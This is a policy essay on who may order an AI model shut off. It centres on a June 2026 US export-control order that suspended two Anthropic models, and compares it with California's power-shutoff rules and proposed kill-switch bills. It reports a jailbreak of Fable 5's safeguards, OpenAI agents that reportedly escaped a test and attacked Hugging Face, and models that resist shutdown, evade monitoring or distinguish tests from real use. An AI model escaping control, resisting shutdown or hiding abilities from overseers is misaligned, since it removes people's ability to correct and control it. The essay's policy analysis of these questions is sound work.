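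Current law probably errs toward too little developer liability for criminal misuse, because it is harder to prove that a developer caused the harm or was careless when rival models have the same ability. Those rival models therefore weaken both the case for restricting the ability and the legal pressure to do so.

None of these amounts is easy to estimate. Anthropic can test whether Fable 5 would help someone make a weapon, but not how likely anyone is to try. A windstorm ends within days, but a model keeps its dangerous abilities. A restriction therefore keeps limiting users until the developer builds a better classifier, defenders fix the flaws an attacker would use, or competitors' models make the restriction pointless.

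Developers who decide separately can also reach a bad result even if each reasons correctly. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each model creates $10 million in expected harm. If one company refuses the dangerous requests, half of its attackers move to the other company's model, so refusing prevents $5 million of harm but costs the first company's users $8 million. If both refuse and attackers have no third model to use, they prevent $20 million of harm at a cost to users of $16 million. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if both companies do it, which would take an agreement between them or a rule that applies to both.

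## Who can order an AI model shut off: the June 2026 case and the rules proposed since

California's utilities decide when to cut power, within rules the CPUC set in advance. AI developers also decide most capability shutoffs themselves. In June 2026, however, the U.S. government used export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed procedures designed for AI.

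### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary program for testing advanced models. The program did not yet exist when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9.

Amazon researchers soon got around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Politico also reported requests that Anthropic pull Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

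The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

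Fable 5 stopped replying to a script run by the software developer Simon Willison less than five hours after the order arrived. The script had been sending the model a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the last reply at 9:57 p.m. The next attempt returned an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8.

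On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter safety classifier. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### The dispute over the order

The administration said it acted to protect national security because hostile actors might bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

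Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that withdrawing every developer's models over such findings would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

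Anthropic had a commercial interest in having this account believed. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, the case for the order looks weak, unless officials knew of something worse that they did not share.

Outside critics mostly objected to the procedure. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, left open whether the order was wise, but criticized the government for improvising with powers that may not legally cover the case and for giving Anthropic no due process. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action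 may have been legitimate.

Some critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. In February, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Allies of the administration denied any connection between the label and the order. Outsiders cannot settle this, which is itself a problem. If officials had published their reasons for the order, people could have judged whether the same reasons would have applied to a company the officials liked.

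### What users lost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total cost of the shutoff. The technology site ServeTheHome reports in *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one of its reviewers' software projects "stopped in its tracks" because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it.

Many businesses had connected Claude to sales systems, coding tools and automated agents, sometimes with settings that adopted the newest model automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every such connection, work out which foreign employees could reach the models through it, and check their contracts before switching to a substitute. The firm described the order as the first known use of U.S. export controls on a particular frontier model.

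The average user probably lost little. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But small losses could add up, because Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 2 million of them each lost $1 a day for 18 days, the total would be $36 million. To be worthwhile, the shutoff would then have had to reduce the probability of a $10 billion disaster by at least 0.36 percentage points. That seems like a lot for a technique that revealed only what other models could also find.

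The order also took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to repair software. They still had other models, but a shutoff meant to prevent cyberattacks interrupted some work on defending against them. Similarly, a power shutoff meant to prevent wildfires can stop the pumps that supply firefighters with water.

### The June order compared with a power cut

Each row of the table takes one of California's rules for preemptive power cuts and compares it with the June order.

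| Power cuts in California | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Utilities disclose the thresholds they use | The Commerce Department disclosed no threshold |
| A cut must be a last resort, and the utility must explain why | Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, but did not publicly explain why a narrower restriction would not do |
| Customers should get warnings one or two days ahead, and again hours before | Users got no warning |
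| Switches limit the cut to dangerous areas | The order named foreign nationals, but everyone lost both models |
| A designated executive decides, and a senior one signs the report under penalty of perjury | A Commerce Department bureau issued the order, and an unnamed official explained it to the press |
| The utility reports on the cut within weeks | Anthropic published a detailed account, and the Commerce Secretary posted a short statement |
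| Regulators check compliance, and anyone can comment | The controls ended without any public review |

The order does badly in nearly every row, but the comparison is unfair in several ways.

The need for secrecy is the main reason to handle AI shutoffs differently from power shutoffs. A utility can publish its wind thresholds without making a fire more likely, but a public description of a hole in a model's safeguards helps attackers find it. Advance warning could also help them. If users had known on Wednesday that Fable 5 would go offline on Friday, anyone planning an attack could have spent two days getting as much out of it as possible. Still, the government could have given Anthropic the details in writing and published a general threshold without revealing the technique.

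Another difference is that a utility decides whether to shut off its own lines, whereas in June the government overruled the company that knew the model best. Anthropic's own decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public is more like a utility's power cut.

California's power cuts of October 2019 were chaotic even though the state had had rules for such shutoffs for seven years, so the first government shutoff of an AI model was unlikely to go smoothly. Losing a three-day-old model is also much less dangerous than losing electricity, so an AI shutoff arguably needs less warning.

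The June order's least justified shortcoming was its failure to limit the area of the shutoff. Anthropic's classifiers could already send cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and a wider safety margin for those requests might have dealt with the danger while everyone else kept using Fable 5. Officials may have doubted that a classifier would work, since the Amazon researchers had just got around one. But the controls ended after Anthropic trained a better classifier, which suggests that a classifier was an acceptable solution all along, or at least once someone had tested it.

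### Who can stop a model now

**The developer.** A company can at any time withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and many have policies on when they would do so. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for its decisions about developing and deploying models. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it also means the company can rewrite commitments that become inconvenient.

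**The U.S. government.** Export controls gave the administration a way to stop Fable 5, but they are poorly suited to shutting down a model. They stopped the whole model only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Export controls would also do little about a model that escaped its developer's control inside the United States.

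The other route is the voluntary program. The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

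OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how voluntary this might be in practice. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

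The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that developers now need the government's permission. This seems mostly right. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that did. But the government's legal authority is weaker than its practical power. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require approval without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls do rest on a statute, so a court might treat them differently.

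The administration reportedly finished designing the program in early August but did not publish the design, so outsiders cannot check how it works. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could give one political party early access as a "trusted partner" and leave out the other without anyone knowing.

**The European Commission.** Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. These powers began in August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them in June. Because they cover only the European market, a European shutoff would be easier to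 limit to the intended users than the June order, since developers can usually tell which country a user is in but not the user's nationality.

Courts might also order a shutoff. California's attorney general, for example, has asked for an order against OpenAI over its escaped agents. None of these authorities can recall a model file that the developer has already published.

### Three proposed triggers

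Members of Congress introduced two shutdown bills on July 23, 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Anthropic circulated a third proposal privately, and Politico published it on October 16.

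| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Required finding | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, none for the others | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
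| Developer's protection | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Appeal to the secretary, then federal court | The judge decides before any shutoff |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of it.

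The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, restrict or shut off their models. Its triggers include deaths and damage, as well as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A model could do any of these last three without hurting anyone, so the bill would sometimes let the government act before a disaster, though not on a prediction alone.

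The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not cover the attack that inspired it. The bill excludes events that happen during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The sponsors surely meant to include an agent that breaks out of a test, and a court might agree, but the bill should cover such cases explicitly.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the more political objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The administration has also considered creating an independent body modeled on the one that supervises U.S. stockbrokers, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

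### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft would make a shutoff much harder to obtain. The danger used to justify one would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours.

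Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main criticisms:

- The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators.
- The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model on.
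- Evaluators would need no license, so Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Calvin's objection is important in principle, because a law that mentions only the harm a shutoff would cause could lead a judge to give that harm too much weight. In practice, the judge would presumably also consider the danger, since the Commerce Department would have to prove it.

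The draft also differs from the framework Anthropic (2026) recommended four months earlier, which offered policymakers a range of options, including emergency restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Anthropic also recommended then that federal law not displace state-law claims outside the specific tasks Congress took over. After the leak, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

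The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft showed that the company feared government power over itself more than a government too weak to control everyone else. Given what happened in June, its fear of government power was reasonable. But a rule meant to prevent another mistaken shutoff could also delay a necessary one. A utility executive can order a power cut on the morning the wind arrives. Shutting off a model could take longer because, although a judge can act quickly in an emergency, government lawyers would first have to prepare a detailed technical case about a model the developer understands better than they do.

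### What the thresholds leave out

All three proposals define danger mainly by how bad an event would be or by what has already happened, and include little about probability. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster this year, an expected loss of $1 billion. A judge might well decide that such an unlikely event is not "imminent". Another model that was certain to cause $900 million in damage and no deaths would have nearly as high an expected loss, but the damage would be too small to qualify under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft.

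The threshold makes more sense as a limit on the government than as a measure of when a shutoff is worthwhile. It keeps officials from withdrawing a model over minor harms, which developers and ordinary courts can handle. The FRONTIER Act does use probability elsewhere, where it would require licensed evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. Congress could apply the same test to emergency orders.

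The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also deals with competing models. It excludes danger from information that people can already find elsewhere, but not if their only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's best argument in June, that rival models could find the same flaws, would therefore not fit this exclusion. (It might still help on another point, because the bill covers help with making a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available".)

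There is good reason not to let a company defend a dangerous ability by pointing to a competitor whose model has it too, because if every company could do this, the government could never restrict any of them. But attackers can switch models, so an order would do little good unless it covered every model with the same ability, and users would then have no equivalent model to switch to.

### Would the proposals have allowed the June order?

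The FRONTIER Act might have allowed the Fable 5 shutoff, which lasted about 18 days. A provisional order under the act can last up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary finding. However, the Commerce Department would have had to give its reasons, say what would end the shutoff, and defend the order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. If Anthropic's description of the evidence is accurate, the department would probably have lost at the hearing.

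The AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed the June 2026 shutoff, because a narrow way around a safeguard is not among the incidents it lists. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would almost certainly have refused, again assuming the company's account is right.

Of the three, the FRONTIER Act seems closest to a workable compromise. The government could act within hours, as a utility can, but would have to justify its action soon afterward, which is more than the CPUC has required of utilities. The restriction would also expire quickly, which matters because officials who fear blame for a disaster may keep a restriction too long unless they have to decide again.

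One gap is that the act's process would be mandatory only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could avoid the hearing by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign competitors, and using export controls again.

### When other services depend on the model

A shutoff could itself be dangerous if a hospital or a power company relied on the model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an early attempt to deal with this. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a "full shutdown" capability before training began, and to describe the conditions under which they would use it. They would also have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

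The clause resembles the CPUC's requirement that utilities weigh the harm from an outage, a duty they largely neglected for years. AI developers might have neglected SB 1047's version too, because the bill set no method for estimating the disruption. The bill also left the decision to the developer and covered only the copies of a model under the developer's control.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would consider requiring developers to prepare milder measures than a full shutoff, such as disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version of the model. Withdrawing a new model would do far less harm if a hospital's scheduling system could switch to last year's model within minutes. The fallback would have to be set up in advance, as a hospital installs a generator before fire season, because neither the developer nor the hospital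 can arrange it in the few hours Anthropic had on June 12.

### A scale for rating safeguard failures

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge a "jailbreak", the usual term for a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each technique on four criteria:

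- **Capability gain.** How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- **Breadth.** For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

The June proposal left open how to combine the ratings, and the Amazon technique shows why that matters. By Anthropic's account, the technique offered almost no capability gain and worked only narrowly, but it seems to have been simple to use and easy to discover. If it scored 1, 1, 5 and 5 on scales from 1 to 5, adding the scores would give 12 out of 20, which sounds fairly serious, while multiplying them would give 25 out of 625, which sounds trivial.

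Multiplying is probably closer to the truth. If a technique gives attackers nothing new, it does not matter how easy it is.

Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is a technique that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Acting at that point would be an emergency response rather than a precaution. A useful scale would also include responses for the lower levels. The companies would also be rating failures in their own products. An independent evaluator could apply the same criteria with less reason to understate the severity.

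### Is there a fire forecast for AI?

A utility can wait for dangerous weather because it can see it coming days ahead. Some warning signs for AI play a similar part.

| Sign of fire danger | Closest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dry vegetation | Tests showing that a model could help with an attack | Models increasingly tell tests from real use |
| A known defect on a pole | A reported jailbreak | Most jailbreaks are minor |
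| Repeated faults on a line | AI agents that escape from tests or evade monitoring | The developer may not notice, or may not report them |
| A forecast of strong wind | Signs that criminals are preparing an attack | Criminals hide their plans |

PG&E's risk score multiplies three probabilities. An equivalent for misuse of AI would be:

chance that someone tries × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the attack then succeeds

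Developers can test the second factor and learn something about the third, but the first depends on what strangers intend to do. AI developers have no record of disasters to learn from that compares with PG&E's years of recorded outages. Any estimate of all the factors multiplied together is therefore mostly judgment.

A single warning sign may also mean less than it appears to. Suppose officials initially see a 5% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious hole. Researchers then find a minor jailbreak in the first week. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time if there were a serious hole, but also 45% of the time if there were none, because minor jailbreaks are common. The chance of a serious hole rises to only about 10%:

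(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.45) ≈ 0.095

Whether 10% justifies a shutoff depends on what the hole would let people do. If it would let them get help with a biological weapon, 10% might easily be enough. The example also offers the best defense of the June order, which is that officials could have treated the Amazon technique as a sign that worse ones existed, even if they did not think it was dangerous in itself. Anthropic had said that someone would likely find a technique eventually that defeated its safeguards broadly, but by the end of June nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

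Repeated incidents are probably a better signal than a single jailbreak. Incidents such as OpenAI's reported losses of control in testing show what a model actually does, so no one has to guess what an attacker might plan. They help only if someone outside the company learns of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to collect evidence while the risks are still uncertain. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, but waiting could leave people unprotected.

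Unlike a windstorm, AI danger also usually has no natural end. The closest equivalent to a storm is the period between a new model becoming able to find software flaws and defenders fixing them. The official who told Axios that Fable 5 should stay offline until the government had hardened its systems was describing such a period. This is a good reason for a temporary shutoff, and it suggests ending the shutoff once those systems are hardened. But when the government lifted the controls, it said only that it had worked with Anthropic. It published no finding that its systems had become safer.

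Shutting off an AI model is in one respect easier to learn from than cutting power. Researchers can keep testing a withdrawn model in isolation, whereas nobody can replay a storm with the power line switched on. The tests can establish whether the model had the feared ability, though not whether a criminal would have used it. The June 2026 tests took about two weeks. If governments published the results after each shutoff, even in general terms, people would gradually learn which warning signs to take seriously.
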